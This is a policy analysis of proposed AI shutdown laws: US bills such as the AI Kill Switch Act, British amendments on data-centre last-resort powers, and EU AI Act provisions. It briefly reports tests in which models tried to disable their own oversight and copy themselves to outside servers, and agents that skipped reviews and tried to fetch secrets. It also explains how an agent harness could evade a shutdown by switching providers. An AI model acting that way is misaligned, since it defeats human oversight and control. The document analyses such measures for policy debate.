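Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler rule in his AI Emergency Button Act. Anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to give it a kill switch, and the company, not the government, would be responsible for using it. According to A News, a Turkish outlet citing *The Hill*, Kennedy asked the Senate on September 16 to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected because he thought an open-ended mandate might cover search engines and medical software. He offered a bipartisan study committee instead, which Kennedy refused. The objection did not defeat the bill, and without a recorded vote it is unclear how many senators would support it.

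Kennedy's bill differs from Lieu's mainly on who decides whether to shut down a model. If the company alone decides, officials cannot shut down a model by mistake or for political reasons, but they also cannot overrule a company that hesitates to do so.

The Frontier Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for refusal, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in July with four other cosponsors. It would also create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organizations to assess AI companies.

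This power would fill two gaps in the AI Kill Switch Act. It covers development, including training, and the secretary could use it before anything had gone wrong. But WLRN's account does not mention any duty for companies to build the means of stopping, and a suspension order takes effect only as fast as the company can carry it out. Congress could pass both bills without contradiction, but two departments would then have overlapping powers over the same companies.

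Some proposals were not yet formal bills in mid-September. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a permanent ban on developing "superintelligence", which would make a shutdown switch for such systems unnecessary. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler had announced a Stop Rogue AI Act, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop ways to discover and control AI agents (systems that carry out tasks without constant supervision). Its guidelines would cover how organizations can track agents and verify who built them. This tracking could matter as much as a shutdown switch, because a company would find it difficult to stop agents it did not know it was running.

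In California, Governor Newsom ordered a study of a kill switch in September 2026. The study puts no obligation on developers, but his decision to order it suggests that his veto of SB 1047 had not ruled out a shutdown requirement.

### Britain's last-resort powers

The British proposals are amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill that updates the security rules for essential services and extends them to data centers and more IT suppliers. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed new clause 12 (NC12) with eleven cosponsors from Labour, the Conservatives, Plaid Cymru and the independents. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) would allow regulations that let the Secretary of State direct the shutdown of a data center, or of an AI system deployed from one, in an "AI security or operational emergency".

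The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that the security or operation of relevant computer systems has been compromised, that an AI system deployed from a data center caused or contributed to this, and that the result poses a catastrophic risk. The risk would count as catastrophic if there were a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

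This test allows earlier action than Lieu's bill in one respect, because the catastrophe need not have happened yet. It also applies whether the AI system acted on its own or a person directed it. But the test requires a compromised computer system. If somebody used a model to design a pathogen and no network was affected, the clause would give the minister no power to act.

NC12 is much more specific than any of the American bills about preparation. If ministers made the regulations, they would have to impose requirements on data centers used for training, deploying or operating AI systems. The operator would have to:

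- install the technical infrastructure needed to comply with a shutdown direction;
- provide a secure communication channel for the minister;
- hold regular emergency exercises, to make sure that it can receive a direction and carry it out safely;
- complete a post-mortem, with an incident report and measures to prevent a recurrence, before it resumes operations.

The channel is important because a direction to stop must be received to take effect. Neither SB 1047 nor the AI Kill Switch Act provides for such exercises. The duties also cover sites used for training, so a direction could halt a training run along with everything else in the building.

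Failing to meet these requirements would be a criminal offense. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator was committing the offense, had committed it or might be about to, regulations could allow officials to close the premises or turn off the systems. The operator would then receive written reasons and could apply to the High Court, which could confirm, vary or cancel the requirements or order compensation. NC12 provides this right to apply only after enforcement action, so an operator that promptly obeyed the original direction would presumably have to rely on ordinary judicial review, with no express right to compensation.

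Within seven days of giving a direction, the minister would also have to lay a report before both Houses of Parliament explaining the reasons for it, and try to arrange debates on the report.

### How the Lords version differs

The clause was not in the Bill when it reached the House of Lords. Lord Clement-Jones (Liberal Democrat), Baroness Kidron (no party) and Baroness Harding (Conservative) proposed a revised version there. The revised version appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), which covers amendments tabled up to August 26.

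Their version gives "AI providers", meaning anyone who deploys AI systems on a substantial scale, the same duties as data center operators. The minister can therefore call a provider when an operator cannot tell which of its customers' jobs is running the dangerous model. It also adds prison sentences of up to two years for the offenses that had no stated penalty in NC12.

The Lords version also covers unreleased models. NC12 counts an AI system only if a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom, or essential services, can use it, so an experimental model that broke out of a British data center during testing would not qualify. The Lords version extends the emergency to any AI system "operating from data centres", so the minister could shut down the site even if the model had no users.

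The redrafting changed the numbering and left an incorrect cross-reference in the part about courts. The duty to give reasons and direct operators to the High Court now refers to the subsection on prison terms instead of the one on closing premises. Parliament would have to correct the reference before an operator could rely on the duty.

Clement-Jones also proposed that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, be able to set safety standards for some frontier systems. If a system's capabilities posed a material risk to essential services and it failed to meet those standards, the institute could require its provider to suspend it. This power would depend on inspection and would not require an emergency. Another amendment, from Kidron, Clement-Jones and Harding, would require the makers of certain AI products to show that the products cannot evade human oversight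 or shutdown, and to obtain the institute's approval before anyone offers them in Britain. This is stricter than requiring makers to keep a shutdown switch ready, and there is no agreed test for whether a product complies.

Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers were still pressing for emergency powers on September 7. According to Kelly, the other half of the problem is British firms' dependence on foreign technology. A British minister can direct a data center in Britain to shut down. If the model also runs in Virginia, the shutdown might remove British capacity but leave the model available to British users over the internet, unless the clause on AI providers could reach the foreign company.

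### What the British government chose instead

Ministers did not take up the last-resort powers. On October 12, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told the Commons that the country must prepare for serious incidents in which AI systems act beyond their instructions, and that government could not rely solely on the companies to manage the risks (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He promised a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents and said the government would consider how the Bill could better protect essential services. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, told ITPro that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

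A week later the government tabled an amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment was meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. The details would follow in regulations after consultation with industry.

Commentators differ on how far the clause goes. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Jack Miller, whose company HelmGuard monitors AI agents, reads it much more narrowly. He writes in *Cyber security* that it lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, pressed the minister to name a case that the clause would cover, and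 he replied that he might need to answer her by letter. Neither commentator describes a power to shut anything down, and their readings are compatible, since a power to demand information can be broad in reach and still lead only to a report.

The two countries' proposals would treat Miller's example differently. His company's agents had changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and, in one case, tried to fetch secrets from live systems, an attempt the firm's defenses blocked. Under the British clause, this is a near miss, which a company reports voluntarily, if at all. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the same behavior by a covered system might qualify as a loss-of-control scenario, and the secretary could in principle respond with an order.

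Part 4 of the Bill might serve as a substitute. It lets the Secretary of State give directions to regulated organizations for national security purposes, and a minister might try to use that power to order a data center to switch off a system. But the operator would have had no duty to install a switch beforehand or practice using it.

### What the law already provides

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the existing law that comes closest to a stop requirement. Its Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". This wording addresses how a stop affects whatever depends on the system, which the American and British proposals barely address.

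The rule has limited relevance to frontier models because it applies to finished systems with high-risk uses, and a general-purpose model does not become high-risk just by being powerful. If an employer presses the button on a hiring tool, the tool stops, but the model behind it keeps running for other users. The duty also does not apply yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed its high-risk rules until December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

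Article 93 of the Act separately allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is necessary and appropriate. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these provisions since August 2, 2026. The power applies to the European market, so a provider could comply and keep the model running elsewhere. The Act does not expressly require providers to build a way to withdraw a model quickly.

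American officials have had to use laws written for other purposes. Lieu's office called it awkward for the Commerce Department to use export law against Anthropic's models. A Texas law lets utilities disconnect large data centers during an electricity shortage, regardless of what their computers are doing. California's SB 53 makes a large developer's shutdown plan binding only if the developer has chosen to publish it.

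### Where each measure stands

The American bills have little time. WLRN noted that the House had only the week of September 14 to act before a recess lasting until after the midterm elections. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 lapses, and a sponsor would have to reintroduce it. The British government still has a majority behind its Bill, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reported that the government planned to pass it on November 30.

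The table gives the latest known status of each measure and separates the duty to maintain a shutdown capability from the authority to use it.

| Measure | Who must keep the means to stop | Who can order or make the stop | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Companies earning $500 million or more from a covered system | Homeland Security secretary, after a covered incident | In committee, mid-September 2026 |
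| AI Emergency Button Act (US) | Sellers of advanced AI models | The company | Fast-track attempt blocked, September 16, 2026 |
| Frontier Act (US) | No such duty reported | Commerce secretary, at an imminent catastrophic risk | Pending in the House, mid-September 2026 |
| Newsom's order (California) | Nobody | Nobody | Study ordered, September 2026 |
| NC12 (UK) | Data center operators | Secretary of State, in an AI emergency | Undecided on June 3, 2026; not in the Bill sent to the Lords |
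| Lords version (UK) | Data center operators and AI providers | Secretary of State, in an AI emergency | Tabled by August 26, 2026; not taken up by the government |
| Government's AI clause (UK) | Nobody | Nobody; the clause concerns information | Added in the Lords; the Bill was not yet law on November 30, 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | Providers of high-risk systems | The people overseeing the system | Adopted; applies from December 2027 at the earliest |
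| AI Act, Article 93 (EU) | No express duty | European Commission | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |

Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs on November 30 that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement allowing people to intervene when AI systems go wrong, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. Ben Lake, a cosponsor of NC12, welcomed the plan, saying that AI systems do not respect national borders. An international agreement could in principle cover the copy in Virginia, which a British direction cannot reach, but Burnham would be asking other governments to accept a principle that his own government has not yet written into its Bill.

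## The case for a legal duty to keep a shutdown capability

Supporters of a shutdown mandate range from people who want AI to advance faster to researchers who want to halt it. In the press release from Ted Lieu's office, Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, stated their shared premise that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down when it malfunctions or escapes human control.

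### Building the switch before the emergency

An emergency might last only hours, too little time to design, install and test a new control. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, pointed to controlled tests in which models tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Senator Kennedy's worst case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors until people can no longer control them.

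Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) develop the argument in the most detail, in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers smarter-than-human AI a threat to human survival. They list 35 measures that governments might need to halt dangerous AI work, and grade how ready each one is. Tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and restricting what chips do at the data-center level both get the top grade. Controls built into the chips get the lowest, which means they lack even functional prototypes. Barnett et al. warn that chips will become harder to track the longer governments wait, and that a future government might want a halt but find it very difficult to carry out.

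These grades suggest that the argument is strongest for chip controls, which would take years to develop and are not required by the AI Kill Switch Act. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, engineers could probably improvise a shutdown when one was needed. Preparation would still help, because they would need an up-to-date list of where every copy runs, someone with the access to stop each one, and a plan for customers who depend on the model. Modern safety devices spread slowly through the American nuclear stockpile, which also gives some support for acting early.

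Barnett and colleagues concede that governments may not take the danger seriously until after an emergency. Kennedy has a similar worry about the Senate, and he rejected Rand Paul's study committee because another study could delay action. He called his own bill imperfect but necessary, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*.

### Low cost and competitive pressure

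Supporters also say that the duty would place little burden on companies. In an August 6 CNBC interview, Rep. Ted Lieu said that his bill would not slow companies' work on their models, and he compared it to crash testing for cars (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The comparison is loose, since carmakers run crash tests before they sell a car and the bill requires no test before a company releases a model.

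The claim about cost is more convincing, because companies that host models already suspend accounts and stop jobs routinely. Anthropic, for example, could hardly have complied when the Commerce Department shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5 without a way to withdraw them.

Supporters of a legal duty say that a company can abandon a voluntary practice when competition makes it inconvenient. AI companies have dropped voluntary safety pledges before, but they could not repeal a law. Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that racing makes companies and governments less able to exercise caution or notice signs of danger. A company in a hurry might fail to update its shutdown mechanism as its systems grow.

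The arguments about cost and competition are in tension. If every company already has a switch that costs almost nothing, competition gives none of them much reason to drop it. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which also backs the bill, expects developers who can shut down their agents to release products sooner and win customers that their competitors can't. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he said. If he is right, the market already rewards a good switch, and companies would build one without a law.

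Supporters can reasonably promise that a mandate would cost companies little and that it would change their behavior, but not for the same system at the same time. Stopping a model on the developer's own servers costs little today. It may be much harder to stop agents that run for weeks, work on customers' machines and start further agents, and a company would have to plan for that when it designed them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* describes the duty as covering a company's AI agents as well as its models. A mandate would cost little while it only matched what companies already do, and it would start to change their behavior when compliance became expensive.

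### What the statute adds

Suppose a company can already stop its hosted model. Lieu's bill would still change its position in five ways:

1. **A continuing duty.** The company could not lawfully retire the switch after a budget cut or a change of management.
2. **Court action in advance.** If the secretary of homeland security believed that a violation was about to occur, the attorney general could ask a federal court to prevent it. A court might, for example, block the release of a system that the company had no means of stopping.
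3. **Outside scrutiny.** The secretary could demand documents and sworn testimony about the switch. At present, outsiders mostly have to take the company's word that it works.
4. **Incident reports.** The company would have to report covered incidents to the government. The bill exempts nonpublic information in these reports from freedom-of-information laws, so other companies might not learn from them.
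5. **An order.** The government could require the company to stop the system after a covered incident, even if the company disagreed.

The fifth change is the largest, because it moves the final decision out of the company. The other four make it more likely that the switch will still exist and work when somebody needs it. None of them extends the switch to more copies. Lieu told CNBC that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which he called "a difficult problem" because people can download them and change them however they like.

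The force of a statute also depends on its penalties. A system that earned $20 billion a year would bring in about $55 million a day, while the penalty for defying a shutdown order would be at most $20 million a day. The company might therefore lose less by defying the order than by obeying it. A court order would probably be a stronger threat, since a judge can punish continued defiance as contempt.

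### Who may give the order

Lieu also argues that the federal government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down a rogue model. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power to order a shutdown quickly. Without a settled process, officials could spend the first hours of an emergency working out which department may instruct which company.

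This worry has some basis. In their list of questions for future research, Barnett and Scher ask whether a US president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do so, and under which legal powers. They also ask what a clear chain of command for shutting down AI training or deployment in the United States would look like. If specialists regard these questions as open, officials may not have ready answers either.

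The Anthropic case only partly supports the argument. The government got two models shut down without a kill-switch law, so it had some authority, but it had no law written for the purpose, with its own triggers and route of appeal. Lieu's bill would be such a law, but as written it would not have applied to those models unless a covered incident had occurred first.

The bill might also save less time than its supporters hope. It sets no deadline for the secretary's decision, and companies have 15 days to report an incident. An order could come within hours of an incident only if the company reported it much sooner than required or the secretary heard about it some other way.

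A formal process could have a diplomatic benefit, because published triggers and judicial review would make shutdowns more predictable for other countries. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that foreign governments had grown wary of Washington's apparent control over American models after the White House abruptly restricted new releases. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on American technology. However, the law would also confirm that an American official can switch off models used around the world.

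### The state that hosts the machines

In Britain, supporters of a shutdown power appeal to national sovereignty and democratic accountability. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* quotes Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, as saying that the UK is "not truly sovereign on AI" if it can't shut down threats on its own soil. ControlAI campaigns for stricter AI regulation and backs Alex Sobel's amendment on data centers. In TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, Lord Clement-Jones calls the power a "vital safety net" and a democratically accountable way to halt a runaway system, for use only as a last resort.

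The practical advantage is that a minister would not need the developer's help. The developer may be in California, but the data center, its staff and its power supply are under the jurisdiction of British courts.

Miotti says the power would help if attackers used British data centers to launch cyberattacks, or if the government had reason to believe that somebody in Britain was developing superintelligent AI that could compromise national security by itself. Sobel's clause suits the first situation much better, since a model still in training might have no users and might not have compromised any computer system. Sobel also planned a separate AI Security Bill that, according to TechRadar, would "effectively halt" the development of superintelligent AI.

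The British government rejected the kill switch in September 2026, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). That argument is weaker in Miotti's first situation, where shutting down the machines would at least interrupt the attack coming from them.

### What supporters want the switch for

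Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. Supporters can still disagree about who should use it, as the sponsors of the proposals do. Kennedy would leave the decision to the companies, Lieu would let a federal department overrule them, and the British sponsors would bypass the developer if necessary and act at the data center.

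The supporters disagree more about what should happen after a shutdown. Nathaniel Moran, Lieu's Republican cosponsor, says that AI will keep advancing, "and it should." Beall wants a braking system that lets American AI accelerate. Both presumably see a shutdown as temporary, with the company fixing the model and restarting it. ControlAI's US director, Connor Leahy, called the same bill "a great step in the right direction" and said more work was needed on the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI. The coalition can agree on a duty to keep a switch because the duty leaves this question open, but it might split once somebody had to decide whether to restart a model.

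### MIRI's international off switch

MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher define an "off switch" as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for halting all dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide, possibly for decades. This is much broader than the ability to stop one company's model. They ask governments to build this infrastructure in advance and "preserve the option to halt." Malo Bourgon, who leads MIRI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that building an off switch doesn't mean shutting down all AI development (openparliament.ca).

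People who doubt that AI threatens human survival could in principle support building this capacity, since it would also help against terrorism and other misuse. But MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the only path its researchers consider acceptably safe: humanity builds the off switch and then probably uses it for a long halt. A government that joined the project only to keep its options open would have partners who expected to use the switch.

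Barnett and Scher divide a halt into three stages. The first deals with an immediate danger, such as an AI system that has escaped from its developer. The second is a pause of months or years, and the third is a moratorium that could last decades. The American and British kill-switch proposals mostly concern the first stage, which Barnett and Scher consider insufficient by itself.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that the shutdown capability should be international because a single country could not hold back development for long. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. The paper therefore proposes an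 agreement under which the two countries would lead a coalition and verify each other's compliance.

The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ceiling is a hundredth of the size at which SB 1047's duties would have begun. Some 2025 models had already exceeded it, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

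To enforce the ceiling, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones and ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Even at their theoretical maximum speed, they would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster could not quickly exceed the ceiling.

Limits on chips would weaken if researchers found ways to train capable models with less computing power, so the agreement also restricts some research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), also from MIRI, examines how inspectors could check compliance with such restrictions. It gives decentralized training as an example of research that governments might need to prohibit because it would undermine verification. A developer who could spread one training run over many small sites might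 not need a site large enough to attract attention.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge serious drawbacks to their agreement, which would forgo some of AI's benefits, give up the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. In November 2025 they believed the agreement would work technically if governments adopted it at once, but wrote that the political will did not exist. Barnett and Scher cite two imperfect precedents, the ban on biological weapons and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They note that AI is likely to be far more useful before it becomes dangerous, and that the same machines can do harmless and dangerous work.

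MIRI suggests that a first version of the off switch might operate only within the United States. Lieu's bill could provide part of it, a way to order a deployed model offline, but the bill does not cover training, which matters most to MIRI.

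## The case against a mandated kill switch

Most opponents of a mandate don't object to companies being able to shut down their own models. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, accepts that a company may sometimes have to shut down a model. He objects to the government requiring the shutdown capability and deciding when to use it. Other critics think a mandate would burden harmless products or miss the copies of a model that matter most.

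### Search engines and prescriptions

Rand Paul blocked Senator Kennedy's bill because he feared it would cover search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch "into drug prescription analysis", according to A News.

Ted Lieu's House bill shows that lawmakers can write a narrower rule. Its thresholds of $100 million in computing costs and $500 million in annual revenue would almost certainly exclude a firm that sells prescription software to clinics. Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, reads the bill similarly in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*. She expects it to cover the developers of frontier models and the first companies that build systems on those models, but not everyday business users, most of whom could not build a switch into somebody else's model anyway.

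Paul's argument is stronger for search engines. Lieu's definition includes any company that operates a system incorporating a covered model, and Bhargava calls it broader than the definitions in the state laws passed so far. A large search engine that writes its answers with a frontier model could qualify, although the bill gives no method for calculating how much of its advertising revenue comes "from" the model. The burden might still be modest, because the company could switch off the written answers and leave ordinary search running.

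The thresholds also offer less protection than they appear to. The secretary of homeland security must update the definitions every year and could lower the thresholds. A company exempt from the duty can still lose the model it depends on. The clinic in Paul's example would have no switch to build, but its prescription software could stop working because its supplier's supplier had used a switch.

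### A switch in one country

The British government objects that a national switch would be futile. On September 11, 2026, a spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not prevent their development or misuse elsewhere, as LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, had some sympathy with the decision. He thinks one country's switch would not work without the cooperation of the model providers and the wider infrastructure, according to Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026).

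Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, argues in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that only shutting down the whole internet would be guaranteed to stop an AI agent. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the surrounding program that gives the model its memory and its role. Nguyen says a harness needs only 20 or 30 lines of code and can run anywhere on the internet. If OpenAI cuts it off, it can send its requests to Anthropic, then to Amazon or Google, and finally to a Chinese company.

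The British statement is about access to models, but the amendment it rejected would switch off machines, which could interrupt an attack running from a British data center. The attacker could start again abroad, but would need new machines and whatever data the agents had saved. The government's argument is good against using a national switch to make a model permanently unavailable worldwide, but less persuasive against using one to delay an attack by a few hours.

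Whether a kill switch is futile also depends on which country controls it. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) describes the result as in effect a global shutdown, because the company could not check its users' nationality at scale. British customers lost the models without warning. The US government can therefore stop an American company's hosted model almost everywhere, while the British government can stop only the part that runs in Britain. Neither can do much about a model hosted in China, and Thierer worries that American developers would bear a burden that their Chinese competitors would not.

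Nguyen's agent is harder to stop, but each time it changes models, the new provider can refuse the account, and the new model may refuse the task or do it badly. Those obstacles mostly disappear if the harness can fall back on a model its owner has downloaded.

### Models that nobody can recall

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, so a law that requires developers to be able to stop every copy amounts to a ban on publication. Limiting the law to copies that the developer controls would avoid that ban but exempt the copies that nobody controls.

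California's SB 1047 began with a fairly strict shutdown duty and ended with a lenient one. After people who publish model weights protested, the June 2024 amendments limited the duty to copies "controlled by a developer". This was a concession that a shutdown duty cannot work on machines outside the developer's control. For published models, the bill relied on checks before release.

A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have the government step in at that earlier point, before release. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill counts an open-source release as a deployment. Nobody could deploy a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless its developer took part in a Department of Energy evaluation program, and violations would carry a penalty of $1 million a day. Developers could comply with this rule, whereas they could not comply with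 a duty to recall downloads. But a mistaken approval would be permanent, because the department could not recall the downloads either.

Lieu's bill is at the lenient end, since a developer that only publishes weights would probably have no duty under it. But its definition depends on who operates a model, regardless of who trained it, so a cloud company that earned $500 million from hosting someone else's published model could have to keep a switch for those copies. Smaller hosts and private users would still be exempt.

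A switch built into the published files would be hard to enforce. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* points out that stopping a local copy requires a way to reach the device remotely and a user who does not disable the mechanism. Anyone who holds the weights can run them with software they choose, so the people most likely to misuse a model would be the first to remove its switch.

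Some people also defend open publication on safety grounds. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, drew a different lesson from his company's breach than Lieu did. He argued, in a statement quoted by Reason, that AI safety would be solved in the open, "with broad access to AI for every defender". A security team with a downloaded model can also keep working when a government shuts down hosted models. British customers could not do this with Anthropic's models in June.

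Every wording of a shutdown duty faces this dilemma, but how much that weakens the case for a mandate depends on where the most dangerous models are. According to Mondaq's article, nearly all AI systems currently run in third-party data centers, where somebody can disconnect them. As long as developers keep their most capable models there, a lenient duty covers the systems that worry its supporters most. The duty would cover less of the danger each time a published model caught up with those systems.

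### When the minimum becomes the standard

Thierer expects that companies under a mandate would meet the government's requirement and stop there, "as opposed to competing on safety", creating a "false baseline of safety". Lieu's bill gives his argument some support, because a company could call itself compliant without ever having tried its switch.

The public might also expect more from the law than it provides. The Hugging Face breach is the bill's best-known justification, but the bill's exclusion for structured testing might exempt it. The bill also covers systems that a company offers to others, whereas Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach involved a model OpenAI had not released. Voters who heard that Congress had passed a kill switch law because of the breach would reasonably assume that it covered similar breaches.

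Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar point about false security when he vetoed SB 1047. But the expert panel he set up on September 18, 2026, to draft an AI safety guide is to consider a kill switch, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026).

A legal minimum can lower companies' standards only if they would otherwise have done better. Some pressure to do better comes from customers. Bhargava reports that companies ask AI vendors for contract terms that let them stop a system, before any law requires it. She treats legislation as a minimum that businesses exceed when their own risks justify it. Those customers would have the same reasons to ask after a mandate passed. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, agrees that a switch would not make AI secure by itself but still sees value in an emergency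 baseline that every frontier developer has to meet.

None of them has evidence of what AI companies do under such a law. Thierer's example comes from commercial drones, where American regulators imposed years of approvals and paperwork while China came to dominate the market. But those rules required permission before flying, while Lieu's bill requires no approval before a release. The comparison fits the Senate's evaluation bill much better.

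A federal minimum would do more damage if Congress also barred states from exceeding it. The Frontier Act, as introduced, would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Shutdown is not among those subjects, but a later bill could restrict state shutdown rules in the same way. Lieu said in November 2026 that he would reject a bill that treated federal standards as a ceiling. Lori Trahan, one of the Frontier Act's sponsors, then circulated a summary of a revision that would keep more protective state laws, but no bill text had followed by November 26.

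### Who pulls the trigger

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who can order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it is justified. This matters because the power to stop a dangerous model could also be used to punish a company or cut people off from a tool they use to find and publish information. Thierer raises First Amendment concerns and calls a mandated switch over any communications technology "extraordinarily dangerous" if somebody abuses it. In 2010 lawmakers considered a similar power, an "internet kill switch" for severe emergencies, but abandoned it partly because government control over the internet could threaten speech and create a single point of failure.

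The June order to Anthropic is a real example of this worry. The Commerce Department acted under export control law, which Congress wrote to stop sensitive goods and technology from leaving the country. The order formally applied to foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but in practice it cut off everyone. According to Small Wars Journal, Alan Rozenshtein argues in *Lawfare* that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use it.

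The Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic in 2026 under a procurement statute previously reserved for foreign adversaries such as Huawei. A federal judge found that this was probably unlawful retaliation for protected speech, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*.

But both episodes happened without a kill switch law, and a statute could restrain officials as well as empower them. Under Lieu's bill, a named secretary would have to find that a covered incident had occurred, choose a proportionate response and defend it in court if the company sued. The bill's graduated measures might also have helped in June. A company that can suspend some users while serving others doesn't have to apply a limited order to everyone, although sorting users by nationality would require checking everyone's identity.

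The restraints have gaps. Lieu's bill would require companies to be able to suspend any account the secretary identifies as posing a risk of "a violation of law or the terms of service", which covers much more than catastrophe. The secretary could order such a suspension only after a covered incident, and only in proportion to it, but the definition of an incident is loose enough to include fairly minor misbehavior by a model. The bill gives the suspended user no right to appeal. Only the company can petition the secretary or go to the appeals court, and a company hoping for government contracts might decide not to.

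Lieu's bill would also leave export law unchanged, so an official who could not show that a covered incident had occurred could still send Anthropic another letter like the one in June.

Anthropic has been lobbying for a bill that would close that second route. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that an independent evaluator would warn the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finding an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or injured. The department would take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to halt the model's release. No other department or official could order a halt. Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting who can stop its products. The procedure is also better suited to a danger found before release than to an attack already under way.

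The British amendment makes a different compromise. According to Computer Weekly, ministers would have to give data center operators as much notice as possible, so that the operators could challenge a shutdown in the High Court. In an emergency, there might be no time for notice.

Every such safeguard delays a shutdown, so lawmakers have to choose how much delay to accept in return for protection against a bad order. The possibility of abuse is a strong argument for involving a judge early and giving affected users a hearing, but a weaker one against having any statute, since officials shut down two models without one.

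### Containment and revoked credentials

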